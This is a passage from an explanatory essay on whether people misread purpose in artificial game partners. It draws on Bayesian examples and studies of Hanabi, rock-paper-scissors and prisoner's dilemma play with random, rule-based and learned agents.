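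This is a good safeguard against human slips, which vary from one occasion to the next. It probably works less well with learned agents, because many of them repeat their arbitrary detours exactly, and repetition persuades people that a detour has a purpose.

### A Hanabi hint in numbers

The same calculation applies to a single hint, here with invented but plausible figures. A card in your hand is playable with probability 0.3. Your partner gives a hint that touches it, meaning the hint points it out. A partner who hints on purpose would touch the card with probability 0.8 if it is playable and 0.1 if it is not. A partner who hints arbitrarily would touch it with probability 0.4 either way. You are 90% sure that your partner hints on purpose.

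You first average over the two kinds of partner:

- P(touched | playable) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76
- P(touched | not playable) = 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.13

Bayes' rule then gives

P(playable | touched) = (0.3 × 0.76) ÷ (0.3 × 0.76 + 0.7 × 0.13) = 0.228 ÷ 0.319 ≈ 0.71

So you play the card. But if your partner hints arbitrarily, the chance that it is playable is still 0.3, because the hint was equally likely whether or not the card was playable.

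You made no mistake in the reasoning. You used Bayes' rule correctly and even allowed for the possibility of an arbitrary partner. It also helps to imagine 1,000 such cards, with 900 partners who hint on purpose and 100 who hint arbitrarily:

| Partner | Playable cards touched | Unplayable cards touched | Share of touched cards that are playable |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hints on purpose (900) | 216 | 63 | 77% |
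| Hints arbitrarily (100) | 12 | 28 | 30% |
| All partners | 228 | 91 | 71% |

A confidence of 0.71 is right for someone whose partners really are mixed in this proportion, but wrong for someone who is unknowingly playing with an arbitrary hinter. Thinking harder about the card won't help, because the error is in the 0.9 probability that the partner hints on purpose. If that probability were 0.5, the answer would fall to 0.51.

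The hint does little to correct your initial 90% confidence that the partner is purposeful. In this example, a purposeful partner touches the card 31% of the time overall and an arbitrary one 40%, so seeing the touch should lower that confidence only to 87%. Baker and colleagues proposed a similar model, in which an observer would judge together whether a moving object is an intentional agent and what its goal is.

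A partner with an unfamiliar code can mislead you more than one who hints for no reason. Suppose the agent learned in self-play to touch cards that its partner should discard, so it touches a playable card with probability 0.1 and an unplayable one with probability 0.8. A touched card is then playable only about 5% of the time, but you still put the chance at 71% because you considered only partners who hint the way you do and partners who hint for no reason.

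### Is over-reading a bias?

Some psychologists would say that the 0.9 reflects a general human tendency. In *It's no accident*, Rosset (2008) proposed that people judge all actions to be intentional by default and have to override this judgment to see an accident. In her first study, participants read sentences such as "He set the house on fire", which describe something a person could do deliberately or by mistake, and chose between the two readings. Those who had to answer quickly chose the intentional reading significantly more often. In another study, some participants judged whether 12 sentences described intentional actions and others judged whether they were pleasant. The first group remembered more of the sentences about unintentional actions, which would make sense if they had to make an extra effort to override the default.

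Hughes, Sandry and Trafimow (2012) ran a similar comparison in *Intentional Inferences are Not More Likely Than Unintentional Ones* and did not find the effect of speed. Their participants also responded faster and more consistently to unintentional actions. If people had to override a default assumption that an action was intentional, those responses should have been slower and less consistent, so it is disputed whether the default exists. Even a reliable effect of speed could have other explanations, since hurrying people may also make them anxious or careless.

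Neither result settles whether people over-read learned agents. The sentences are about humans, and they are ambiguous, so they have no right answer. If people in a hurry say that he set the fire deliberately, this may reveal their default, but not a mistake. To call that default a bias in the sense of an error, you need to know how often it misleads people, which depends on whom they usually deal with.

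One argument for reading purpose into a partner's moves is that it is the best policy with other humans. In the card example, suppose that a successful play gains as much as a failed one loses. Playing touched cards then gains more than it loses on average if at least 49% of partners hint on purpose. Someone who has only played with cooperative humans has good reason to believe the share is much higher.

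In *Improving Multi-Agent Cooperation using Theory of Mind*, Lim, Tio and Ong (2020) built an agent for a cooking game modeled on Overcooked. It uses Bayes' rule to infer which job its partner is doing, and leaves that job alone if the partner is closer to it. Paired with humans, it scored about 122 points more than a version that ignored the partner's intentions (95% confidence interval: 70 to 174), in a game where a dish served at once earned 150 points. This is evidence that interpreting people's movements helps an agent cooperate with them, though here a program was interpreting people, rather than people interpreting a program.

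In simulated Hanabi games between programs, Eger and colleagues found that reading intention into hints raised scores with one partner and lowered them with another. They tested two versions of an agent that gave hints in the same way but treated incoming hints differently. The literal version played only cards it knew to be playable. The interpreting version assumed that hints followed Grice's maxims and played a card that a hint had pointed to if it might be playable. Over 10,000 games with a partner that gave purposeful hints and interpreted them the same way, the interpreting version averaged 17.1 points and the literal version 14.6. With an older program that gave hints merely to add information, and sometimes at random, the interpreting version averaged 6.9 and the literal version 13.0.

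Interpretation therefore raised the score by 2.5 points with the first partner and lowered it by 6.1 with the second. At those rates, it raises the average score only if more than about 71% of partners are like the first, a much higher share than the card example required. The real threshold is probably higher, because Eger and colleagues did not score games lost to three mistakes as zero.

So the defense is strong for a person's first few moves with an unknown partner, when human experience is the best guide available. It is weaker for someone who knows that the partner is a program trained with copies of itself, because that knowledge is a specific reason to doubt the 0.9, and Bayes' rule requires taking it into account.

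The defense is also too convenient, since almost any error becomes a sound inference if you are free to choose the assumptions behind it. The experiments on inverse planning don't remove this freedom, because the researchers chose the value of β that best fitted the participants' answers. A good fit shows that people reason as if agents were rational to some degree, but not that they judge that degree correctly.

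A fair test could ask players how likely they think it is that the partner hints on purpose, and then convince them that its hints are arbitrary. If they go back to treating a touched card as 30% likely to be playable, their error came from a wrong model of the partner. If they accept that the hints are arbitrary but still play the cards, the error is a bias.

The 2009 maze experiments are weak evidence that people can adjust. In the second experiment, the instructions added that scientists were not sure how the aliens decided where to go, and the best-fitting β dropped from 2.0 to 0.5. Baker and colleagues suggest that the new wording may have made participants expect more erratic behavior. But the task also changed, from judging the alien's current goal to judging an earlier one, and they think the added difficulty may also have made people less sure of their answers.

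## Do people see strategy in random play?

In experiments at several laboratories, people play against what they believe is a person, a robot or a program, but a computer draws every move at random. Any strategy they see in those moves therefore comes from the players themselves.

Rock-paper-scissors is convenient for testing this because a random opponent has no pattern to learn. Whatever you choose, you are equally likely to win, lose or draw. But in ten rounds, the opponent has about a 20% chance of beating you at least three times in a row, which you could easily mistake for insight into your habits.

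Researchers designed most of these experiments to study how the brain responds to other minds, not how often people mistake random play for strategy. Only some experiments recorded what players believed about their opponents' moves, so there is less evidence on this question than one might expect from the number of experiments.

### The same moves under different labels

In the experiment by Abu-Akel and colleagues, 24 students played rock-paper-scissors in a brain scanner. They believed they had four opponents: a professional player, a person following a fixed script, an artificial intelligence called AIRPS that could analyze their strategy, and a simple program following a script. AIRPS did not exist, and all four opponents moved at random. Each student played 50 rounds against each opponent, in blocks of ten. The researchers asked the students to predict their opponents' moves and offered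 £10 to the highest scorer. The "human" opponents missed 3% of their turns so that they would seem more real.

In interviews afterward, none of the students doubted the cover story about the four opponents. Their results did not differ significantly between opponents, as you would expect when all four play at random. But when students believed that an opponent was choosing its moves freely, the scans showed more activity in several brain regions that people use to reason about what others believe and want. This was true for both the supposed human and the supposed computer. Believing that the opponent was human rather than a computer made a difference in only two of these regions.

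It would be a stretch to say that these students saw strategy in random play, because the researchers had told them that two of the opponents were trying to outwit them. A student who looked for a plan in AIRPS's moves was reasonably trusting the researchers rather than inventing a mind unprompted. The brain activity suggests that the students were thinking about what the opponent might be thinking, but it doesn't show what they believed, since a person can look for a strategy for 50 rounds and conclude that there isn't one.

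*The role of social cognition in decision making* (Frith and Singer, 2008) describes an earlier experiment that came closer to recording beliefs. Participants played rock-paper-scissors against a supposed human and a supposed computer, and were told that the computer followed simple rules based on the player's last move. During the scanned part of the session, both opponents played a random sequence. Afterward, all the participants said the two had felt distinctly different. They described the human as a rational agent with beliefs, intentions and desires, and the computer as following a prior design.

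Both descriptions closely matched what the experimenters had said but were wrong about the random sequence, which involved neither beliefs nor rules. The random moves evidently did little to contradict either story, although the participants were describing the whole experience, and the play may have differed outside the scanned period.

*Can Machines Think?* (Krach, Hegel and colleagues, 2008) varied the opponents' appearance as well. Twenty men played a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the standard version, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The men first met their four opponents around a table: a laptop, a pair of Lego arms that pressed buttons, a child-sized robot with a face and hands, and a man. All four opponents then made random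 choices in the game.

Players rated partners as more intelligent the more human they looked, and activity in two brain regions associated with reasoning about minds rose in the same order. Some players talked to the child-sized robot or insulted it during the practice session. One complained that it "always knows what I am playing". With only two options, a random partner will match a player's choice about half the time, so this player would have seen plenty of apparent evidence for that belief.

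That complaint is a clear case of misattribution, but it is only one remark. Krach and colleagues asked players about their partners' strategies, but the ratings they report are of fun, intelligence, competitiveness and sympathy. A player may think a robot is intelligent because of its face without seeing any plan in its moves. If players did see plans, it didn't show in their choices. About 60% of their choices were competitive, and neither the choices nor the reaction times differed significantly between partners. *Going Beyond the "Synthetic Method"*, a review of research on robots and the brain, attributes the differences in brain activity in such games to what people believe about the agent, since the interaction is fully controlled.

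In *Beyond human-likeness*, Jastrzab, Chaudhury and colleagues (2024) had 42 men play rock-paper-scissors against a woman, two robots and a computer. The researchers stressed to the players that the computer used a random algorithm while the other three were trying to win, but they actually controlled the wins and losses for all four. The players still gave the four opponents similar ratings for strategy, with no significant differences.

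The equal ratings could mean that people saw as much strategy in a program declared to be random as in a human being, or that they saw little strategy in any of the four opponents. It is also unclear whose strategy they were rating. Jastrzab and colleagues list "strategic" among the qualities of the opponents, but elsewhere interpret the ratings as showing that players knew their own strategies worked no better against one opponent than another.

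The brain scans didn't clearly show people reasoning about minds either. The relevant regions were no more active during play than at rest, which surprised the researchers. One explanation they consider is that players thought less about their opponents' minds once they found their strategies weren't working. Six of the 42 players questioned whether the videos of their opponents were live, but excluding them didn't change the results.

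### Asking whether the partner responded

The most direct evidence comes from *Neural correlate of human reciprocity in social interactions* (Sakaiya, Shiraito and colleagues, 2013), in which 26 people played the prisoner's dilemma with four partners, for 20 to 23 rounds each. The researchers presented two partners as human and two as computers, but didn't tell the players how any of them would play. One partner of each kind cooperated at random half the time. The other played tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the player's previous move. Afterward, the researchers asked the players whether they felt that each partner had responded to their choices.

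These are the numbers who said yes:

| Partner's label | Random partner | Tit-for-tat partner |
|---|---:|---:|
| Computer | 21 of 26 | 15 of 26 |
| Human | 12 of 26 | 20 of 26 |

(One table in the paper implies 14 for the random human, but the text and the statistical model both give 12.)

21 of 26 people thought that a program choosing at random had been responding to them, which is the strongest laboratory evidence of misattribution in this group of experiments. But only 15 said the same of the computer that really was copying them. Participants' answers about the two computers were right in 20 of 52 cases, no better than guessing, while their answers about the supposed humans were right in 34 of 52. In this experiment, the human label made people more accurate and less likely to see a response in random play.

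The reason is unclear. A random partner's move will match your previous one about half the time, and each match can look like a reply. If you keep cooperating, a tit-for-tat partner will too, so you can't tell it from a program that always cooperates. This might explain the answers about the computers, but it doesn't fit those about the humans. Players who noticed that the tit-for-tat human was responding had cooperated in 86.8% of rounds, compared with 48.5% for those who missed it.

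People's play reflected their partners' behavior better than their answers did. They cooperated in 74.1% of rounds with tit-for-tat partners and 43.0% with random ones, and the label didn't significantly change this difference. They may have drifted toward whichever move gave better results, without working out what the partner was doing. An experimenter who looked only at their moves would have greatly overestimated how well they understood the computers.

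In the random sessions, players who wrongly believed that their partner was responding scored higher on average than those who didn't. The experiment does not show that the belief caused the higher scores, but it does show that players can hold a false belief about a partner without scoring worse.

These numbers deserve caution. The sample was small, and players answered a yes-or-no question about all four partners only after the last game. The question itself may have suggested to players that their partners were responding to them. "It responded to me" is also a weaker claim than "it had a strategy", because a player could believe that the computer was reacting without having any idea what it was trying to do.

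### Missing a real response

A label can also lead people to overlook a pattern that exists. In *Computer anthropomorphisation in a socio-economic dilemma*, Cogoni, Fiuza and colleagues (2023) had 41 men play 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against each of three opponents, presented as a human, a computer and a roulette. Each opponent was introduced with a picture and a vague description. The same algorithm played all three.

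This algorithm was only partly random. The player moved first, and the algorithm then returned cooperation 67% of the time and defection 90% of the time. It was also set to return cooperation in at least the first four rounds so that first impressions would be similar. The experiment therefore tests how a label changes people's treatment of a partly responsive opponent, not whether they see strategy in random moves.

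The players cooperated with the computer 41% more often than with the roulette, and with the human 38% more often. The difference between human and computer was about 3% and not significant, but given the margin of error, the real difference could be more than 10% in either direction. The order of play may have mattered too, perhaps because the computer seems more like a person to someone who has just played the roulette. Players who met the roulette first cooperated with the computer 61% more often than with the roulette. For those who met the computer first, the difference was 25% and not significant.

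The payoffs show what the players missed. Each player earned €2 if both cooperated and €1 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned €3 and the other nothing. At the algorithm's rates of response, the expected earnings from a single move were:

- Cooperate: 0.67 × €2 = €1.34
- Defect: 0.90 × €1 + 0.10 × €3 = €1.20

Cooperating was therefore slightly better against all three opponents. Defecting would earn €1 more every round against a real roulette wheel, which would ignore the player's move. The men who defected more against the roulette were acting sensibly on a wrong label. They made the same kind of mistake as the commentators who took AlphaGo's move 37 for an error, though each defection cost them only about 14 cents.

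### Does unpredictability make things seem to have minds?

The experiments so far mainly varied what people believed about the opponent, whereas Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010), in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, varied how predictable a thing was. They proposed that people attribute minds to objects partly to understand and predict them. Random behavior is hard to predict, so if they are right, it should encourage people to look for a mind.

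In a first survey, 49 students rated how often their computers had problems and how much the computers seemed to have minds of their own. The two ratings correlated at 0.52. Many things could explain the correlation, such as how much the students knew about computers, so the researchers then ran experiments.

In one experiment, 32 people read descriptions of 30 gadgets, including an alarm clock called Clocky. Some read that the owner could program Clocky either to run away or to jump on them when they pressed snooze. Others read that it would do one or the other, but the owner could not choose which. Participants then rated how much each gadget had a mind, intentions, free will, consciousness and emotions, on a scale from 1 to 7. Unpredictable gadgets averaged 2.02 and predictable ones 1.69. In a similar experiment with 23 people in a brain scanner, average ratings for "a mind of its own"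 were 2.73 for unpredictable gadgets and 1.58 for predictable ones, on a scale from 1 to 5. Unpredictable gadgets also produced more activity in a brain region involved in thinking about other people's minds.

These differences are reliable, but even unpredictable gadgets had average ratings below the midpoint on both scales. Few people seriously believed that an alarm clock had intentions, but unpredictability made them somewhat more willing to describe it that way.

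In the experiment that most resembles meeting an artificial partner, 55 visitors to a Chicago museum each typed ten yes-or-no questions to what they thought was the operating system of Asimo, a humanoid robot. The answers had nothing to do with the questions. One group received five yeses and five noes in random order, another eight yeses and two noes, and a third two yeses and eight noes. The even-split group attributed more mind to Asimo than the other two groups combined, but in separate comparisons it differed significantly only from the group that got mostly noes.

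Asimo gave no group a meaningful answer, so the ratings did not depend on whether it made sense. They apparently depended on how mixed its answers were. If this extends to learned agents, people should see more of a mind in an agent that keeps choosing its actions at random than in one that always breaks ties the same way. Nobody tested that here, and seeing a mind in an agent is different from reading a plan into one of its moves.

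Waytz and colleagues also found that people anthropomorphized an agent more when they had an incentive to predict it accurately. In a final experiment, thinking of something in human terms made it seem more predictable and easier to understand. Someone who plays with a learned agent for a shared score has a similar incentive to predict it. Treating the agent as a person may then make its moves feel understandable, even if the player's explanation of them is wrong. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* still describes the wish to understand and predict an agent as one motive for anthropomorphism.

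Surprise can also come from behavior that seems to serve a purpose. Hart's *CS 309 Autonomous Intelligent Robotics* describes a 2010 experiment in which Short, Hart and two colleagues at Yale programmed a humanoid robot to play rock-paper-scissors. The robot played 20 fair rounds with some participants and cheated against others in one of two ways. In one version, it cheated on three rounds. Those it cheated rated the game as less fair and honest, and the cheating changed the mental states they attributed to the robot.

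The robot cheated only when it was programmed to, not because it wanted to win, so in that sense people misread it. But cheating isn't arbitrary like a random move, because it helps one side and so suggests an obvious goal. The programmers chose it for that reason. We can't tell from the experiment whether an equally surprising action that helped nobody would have had the same effect.

### When people assume a mistake

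People don't always assume that a machine's odd remark is intentional. In *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*, Rao, Wu and Cai (2025) studied how people interpret remarks that don't fit the conversation. In a typical exchange, one speaker says "I ate fried chicken all day today" and the other replies "You ate so healthily!" The researchers told 30 people that a human had written the replies and 29 that an AI companion had. Both groups read the same Chinese dialogues, which the researchers had written to make such replies seem ironic.

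After the main experiment, the participants chose an explanation for each reply that didn't fit. The main explanations were:

| Explanation | "Human" replies | "AI" replies |
|---|---:|---:|
| Irony | 842 | 634 |
| Misunderstanding | 177 | 455 |
| Politeness | 102 | 40 |

Among these replies, people attributed 40% of the AI's to misunderstanding but only 16% of the human's. Their brain responses to irony were also weaker when they thought an AI had written it, including a response that researchers associate with working out a nonliteral meaning. People were less willing to credit the AI with a message, but they still attributed 56% of its replies to irony, the most common explanation.

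Rao and colleagues cite an earlier study with a different result, in which people rated irony from an AI system that predated today's language models as about as ironic and intentional as human irony. They suggest those participants may have automatically applied the habits of human conversation, or treated the system as an extension of its programmers. People's expectations of machines may have changed since then, which is also a reason to be cautious about the older game experiments.

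The irony study also differs from the game experiments in that it offered "misunderstanding" as an explanation, and its replies looked like mistakes an AI might well make. Rock-paper-scissors players had no such cue. Paper is always a legal move and never looks like a malfunction, so a player has little reason to think the opponent chose it by mistake. Similarly, the rules of Hanabi require hints to be literally true, so even a pointless hint doesn't look like an error.

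## What happens when people play Hanabi with artificial partners?

In 2017, Eger and colleagues tested how well people play Hanabi with programs whose hints may or may not have a purpose. The 224 players, most of whom knew board games well, played 1,211 two-player games with three agents. None of the agents was learned, but because they followed hand-written rules, we know how they chose their hints.

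The agents differed in how they gave hints and how they read the ones they received:

| Agent | How it gives hints | How it reads the human's hints |
|---|---|---|
| Outer | To add information, sometimes at random | Literally |
| Intentional | To get the human to act on a card | Literally |
| Full | To get the human to act on a card | As instructions to act |

Players saw their partner's moves in a browser window. They did not know which agent they had or how it worked.

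### Why people take information as an instruction

Eger and colleagues expected players to assume that a hint is about the cards it points to and concerns something they can do now. A team scores only by playing cards, so the natural conclusion is "play this". *Hat-game strategies in Hanabi* (2018), a blog post by SmartBot's author, calls this reading "highly intuitive for human beings".

Outer often fails to meet this expectation. Fukushima and colleagues summarize its rules from the public code, but did not check that the experiment used exactly that version. When Outer doesn't know of a card in its own hand that it should play or discard, it looks for a playable card in the human's hand that it hasn't fully described. If it finds one, it names the card's color or rank, choosing between them at random. If it finds none, it picks any card in the human's hand that it hasn't fully described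 and names something new about it.

The human can't tell which of these rules produced a hint. Outer picks a card at random only when none of the cards it could still describe is playable, so the card it picks is always unplayable. Outer gives these hints because it has no better move, but they look to a human like instructions to play the card, and a human who follows one will lose a life.

### How Intentional predicts the reader

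Intentional can see the human's cards, so it first sets a goal for what the human should do with each one. The human should play playable cards and discard useless ones, may discard a card if another copy remains, and should keep the rest.

The agent then predicts the human's response to every possible hint. In these predictions, the human plays any card the hint points to if, as far as the human knows, that card might be playable. If the card can't be playable but might have another copy, the human discards it. The human leaves all other cards alone.

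The agent rejects any hint that would lead the human to play the wrong card or discard one that matters. Each remaining hint earns 3 points for every card the human would correctly play, 2 for every useless card the human would discard, and 1 for every spare copy. The agent gives the hint with the highest total, or does something else if no hint earns any points.

Suppose the red stack has reached 1, the other stacks are empty, and nobody has discarded anything. The human holds a red 2, a red 4, a blue 1, a green 3 and a white 5, and has received no hints. Applying the rules gives:

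| Hint | Points to | Predicted response | Result |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Red | Red 2, red 4 | Play either card | Rejected |
| Blue | Blue 1 | Play it | 3 |
| Green | Green 3 | Play it | Rejected |
| White | White 5 | Play it | Rejected |
| 1 | Blue 1 | Play it | 3 |
| 2 | Red 2 | Play it | 3 |
| 3 | Green 3 | Discard it | 1 |
| 4 | Red 4 | Discard it | 1 |
| 5 | White 5 | Keep it | 0 |

The Intentional agent rejects the hint "red" even though it points to a playable card, because the human might play the red 4 instead. The Outer agent would choose to hint about the red 2, the highest playable card, and say "red" half the time.

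Even Intentional's hints are partly arbitrary. Three hints tie at 3 points here. The published procedure checks colors before ranks and switches only to a strictly higher score, so the agent gives the hint "blue", although "1" would have pointed to the same card. The choice of color over rank comes from the order in which the program checks its options, but a human partner may look for meaning in it.

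### Scores with human partners

Eger and colleagues assigned each player a random agent for the first game and then asked what the player thought of it. Players could then keep playing for as long as they liked, with a randomly chosen agent each game.

In the first games, people scored higher on average with Intentional than with Outer (p < 0.0001). Siu and colleagues later surveyed published results and reported an average of 15.0 for Intentional playing with people. For comparison, Eger and colleagues estimated from their own experience that two people playing together for the first time should score between 15 and 20.

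Full produced some of the best first games but also many poor ones, and its average score was significantly lower than Intentional's. The two agents choose hints and discards in the same way and differ only in how they interpret the human's hints. Full's poor games therefore probably arose when the program misattributed intent to the human, taking a hint as an instruction the human hadn't meant to give. Over all 1,211 games, the difference was no longer significant.

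As players gained experience, their scores with Full rose slightly but their scores with Outer fell. Eger and colleagues suggest that players had learned to expect purposeful hints, and that Outer violated this expectation. If they are right, practice with purposeful partners made people worse at playing with an arbitrary one. A change in who kept playing is unlikely to explain the decline, since the people who stayed were probably keener and better than average. But Eger and colleagues' explanation remains a guess, because nobody asked players what they thought Outer's hints meant.

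The simulated games described earlier give a cleaner measure of how much such a misreading can lower scores. Full, the interpreting agent, averaged only 6.9 with Outer, while two copies of Outer averaged 12.8. Eger and colleagues attribute this both to Full misinterpreting Outer's random hints and to Full's own hints often not telling Outer enough to act. But the second problem also affects Intentional, the literal agent in those games, which gives hints in the same way and did much better with Outer. The difference between Full and Intentional must therefore come from how Full reads Outer's hints, including informative hints that weren't meant as instructions as well as the random ones.

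Full keeps trusting hints no matter how many plays fail. People are more flexible, so we shouldn't expect them to score as low as 6.9.

Players who thought their agent acted more intentionally also tended to like it more and rate it as more skilled. Kendall's rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1, were 0.45 and 0.52. Eger and colleagues take this as further evidence that people prefer agents that act intentionally. However, players who had just had a good game may have rated their partner highly on everything.

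Liang, Proft and colleagues (2019) also built an agent around Grice's ideas, in *Implicit Communication of Actionable Information in Human-AI Teams*. They compared it with an agent that ignored what hints imply, and collected 904 completed games and 246 surveys. Players were 71% more likely to think their partner was human when it used implicature. According to Siu and colleagues, this was the only significant survey result, and the agent averaged about 15 points with people, similar to Intentional's average.

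So people noticed, at least indirectly, whether hints carried implied messages. But "was your partner human?" is a question about the partner as a whole, so a player could answer yes because several hints made sense and still have misread the rest.

### SmartBot against Other-Play

Siu and colleagues' 2021 experiment used two artificial partners: a learned Other-Play agent with the extra prediction task, and SmartBot, the highest-scoring rule-based agent in games with copies of itself. In an earlier test by Hu and colleagues, an Other-Play agent had averaged 15.8 points with people, arguably the best published result for any Hanabi agent at the time.

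Each of the 29 participants played three games with one agent and then three with the other. They didn't know which was which, and the order varied. After each game they rated 12 statements, such as "I understand the agent's intentions", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). At the end they compared the two agents directly.

The scores did not differ significantly between the agents (p = 0.709), but players preferred SmartBot, trusted it more and found it more reliable. They also thought that they understood it better, that it understood them better, and that it was the better player.

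Some players preferred SmartBot even though they scored much higher with Other-Play. One scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot, yet expressed the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. Two others expressed the same preference, though one scored 57 with Other-Play and 28 with SmartBot, and the other scored 68 and 48. Of the five players whose totals differed most between the agents, four scored higher with Other-Play.

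After the Other-Play agent failed to act on several hints, one player said in a comment recorded during the game, "I gave him information and he just throws it away", and then wondered what the point was. This could happen if the agent used a private code. Siu and colleagues mention that some Other-Play agents use a color hint to mean "discard your fifth card", which a human wouldn't discover without watching many games. They did not check whether their own agent did this, so we don't know whether it misread the hints, read them correctly but preferred another move, or couldn't interpret them at all.

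The comments also explain why mental workload was the only direct comparison in which players did not favor SmartBot. Players sometimes found Other-Play undemanding because they had given up on cooperating with it. A low workload, normally a point in a partner's favor, could here mean that the human had stopped interpreting its moves. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where most of the researchers worked, also reports that players gave up, and that experts did so more often than others.

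### Why experts were harsher

Siu and colleagues classed 19 participants as experts and 10 as novices, based on self-reported experience. The two groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of SmartBot. But experts rated Other-Play much lower than novices did on five statements about how well the team played, its teamwork, the player's comfort, and whether each side understood the other's intentions. On four of the five, the groups differed by more than one standard deviation. Novices rated the two agents about equally.

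Experts may misread Other-Play more often because they know more conventions, such as the finesse, and so have more ways to find a message in a hint.

But the ratings could equally mean that experts had fewer unnoticed misreadings rather than more. Experts disagreed more strongly than novices that they understood the agent's intentions. A player who reports not understanding the agent has at least noticed a problem, while a novice who invents a reason for every hint may report understanding it well.

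Siu and colleagues offer a different explanation. Experts often decide by recognizing a familiar type of situation, and an unpredictable partner makes this skill less useful. As evidence, they note that experience correlated significantly with score in SmartBot's games but not in Other-Play's. This evidence is weak because the correlations were 0.25 and 0.19, and with so few games, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

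*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) found a similar pattern with two other agents, tested with players who included experts with more than 500 hours of Hanabi. Both agents outscored the human experts as partners for a varied group of strangers. But the agents tended to do better with non-experts, while experts did clearly better with each other. The groups were small and the margins of error were large. Many advanced players also prefer other variants of the game and familiar partners, with whom they can discuss strategy afterward, so the test did not show experts at their best.

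If the pattern is real, shared conventions are a plausible cause. Two experts can rely on a finesse because each knows the other will recognize it. With an agent that doesn't use it, knowing the convention is useless or even misleading.

### A larger and less clear comparison

In 2025, Siu and colleagues published a much larger experiment with 241 players. The agents included SmartBot, Other-Play, off-belief agents and RandomBot, which chose its moves at random. During the games, players could press a button to mark a partner's move as questionable.

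This time, players rated SmartBot and Other-Play about equally. The earlier preference for SmartBot may therefore have depended on the 29 people who took part, two-thirds of whom considered themselves experts. It may also have depended on the comparison, since someone choosing between two partners will notice different faults from someone who has met, say, a partner that plays at random.

The off-belief agents received high ratings. The experiment doesn't establish why, but people should find their hints easy to read. Depending on the level of training, either the hints carry little beyond their literal content, or a color hint usually means "play this", as most people would assume.

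Siu and colleagues also looked for measurements of the agents alone that would predict which agents people liked. The team's final score predicted this less well than measures such as the variety of an agent's actions and how well it played with other AI agents. This fits the 2021 result, where players disliked a partner they had scored well with.

The button is valuable because it records a reaction to a single move, while a survey covers a whole game. But it can only catch moves that look wrong to the player. If an agent arbitrarily hints at a worthless card, the human might keep it for ten turns, believing the agent wanted it saved. The human has misread the hint but has no reason to press the button. A move that does look questionable may also have been excellent, as AlphaGo's move 37 was.

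Moves that look wrong are still costly. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's account of the 2021 experiment says that illogical moves broke players' trust. Bayes' rule shows why one such move can outweigh many ordinary ones. Imagine that you are 90% sure your partner acts on purpose, and it then discards a card that you have both identified as playable. If a purposeful partner would do this 1% of the time in such a position and an arbitrary one 20%, your confidence should fall to about 31%:

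(0.9 × 0.01) ÷ (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.009 ÷ 0.029 ≈ 0.31

In the earlier hint example, where the figures were also invented, an ordinary hint lowered the same 90% only to 87%. A player who has seen a visibly irrational move is therefore less likely to read too much into later hints. But if the agent usually hints on purpose and only discards badly, a player who stops trusting it altogether will ignore good hints.

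### When a pause looks like a hint

Players can also read meaning into how long a partner takes to move. *Wait a Second* (Eger and Gruss, 2019) gives an example from games between people. If your partner gives you a hint about a card immediately after you draw it, the speed suggests that the card is important, so you will interpret the hint differently than if it came after a long hesitation. An agent's delay, however, may depend only on how much computation the position requires or how busy the computer is.

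To show how much information timing can carry, Eger and Gruss built a pair of agents that never use hints to communicate. Each agent has 40 milliseconds for its turn, divided into ten slots. It chooses which slot to move in to tell its partner which of the partner's five cards to play or discard. These agents averaged 19.4 points.

The agents' most common mistake was playing the same card one after the other. In an improved version, an agent that has just seen its partner play a card avoids playing one itself. If a hint token is available, it gives a random hint just to pass the turn, and its partner ignores the content. The average score rose to 23.2.

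No humans played with these agents, and Eger and Gruss don't suggest that they should. If you watched such a game, you would see two excellent players occasionally exchange hints, and you would probably try to work out what the hints meant. But the hints mean nothing, because the agents communicate through timing differences of a few milliseconds, which you cannot perceive.

*Emergence of Cooperative Impression With Self-Estimation, Thinking Time, and Concordance of Risk* tested how people react to longer delays. The researchers, at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, used a rule-based agent that gives random hints or discards random cards when it has no better move. One version always took 3.5 seconds to move. Another normally took 3.5 seconds but waited 7.5 seconds before a random hint and 9.5 before a random discard, to imitate a person who is reluctant to do either.

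Twenty students played two games with each version. Average scores were almost the same, at 16.1 and 16.3, but the version with varying delays seemed to the students to worry more. Only eight students noticed the difference in timing. Those eight also gave the two versions significantly different ratings for cleverness and friendliness.

Fifteen of the students then compared the varying version with one with similar delays at random points. The researchers told them that only the timing differed, but they still rated the agent as cleverer when its delays matched its actions. Their ratings of how well they understood its intent also differed significantly. Again, the scores were nearly identical (16.1 and 16.0).

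These students were partly misreading the agent. It wasn't worrying or thinking during the extra seconds, and it chose its moves by the same rules in every version. But the delays were informative, because a long pause before a hint meant the hint was random. A player could correctly take the pause to mean that the agent had nothing useful to tell them, or wrongly take it as a sign that the agent had considered the hint carefully. The questionnaire can't distinguish these players, since both could say they understood the agent's intent.

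To hide which players were agents, the researchers in the 2022 experiment with experts gave everyone random usernames and made the agents wait before moving. An agent waited longer when its estimates of its possible moves were closer together. A human who took a pause as a sign of doubt would therefore often have been correct, even though the agent had no need to wait.

### Stand-ins for people

Experiments with people are slow, and different researchers' results are hard to compare. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) therefore offer "human proxy" agents, developed from a large set of human games, as stand-ins for people. Other researchers can test their agents with these proxies in two-player and three-player Hanabi. The team hosts the proxies itself so that nobody can train an agent directly against them, and has published only 3,079 of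 the human games to encourage methods that need little data.

A proxy is a more realistic partner than another self-play agent because it should respond to a hint roughly as people like those in the data would. If an agent's arbitrary hints lead human players to make bad plays, proxies should make many of the same plays, and the score will fall. Proxies can therefore help find hints that people are likely to misread.

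A proxy that imitates human players reproduces their actions but not the thoughts behind them. If it plays a card after a color hint, we don't learn whether those players took the hint as an instruction or thought the card was a good risk. We also can't use a proxy to learn how a person would play differently after discovering that their partner is strange, unless the data contain enough games with such partners.

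### Language models as partners

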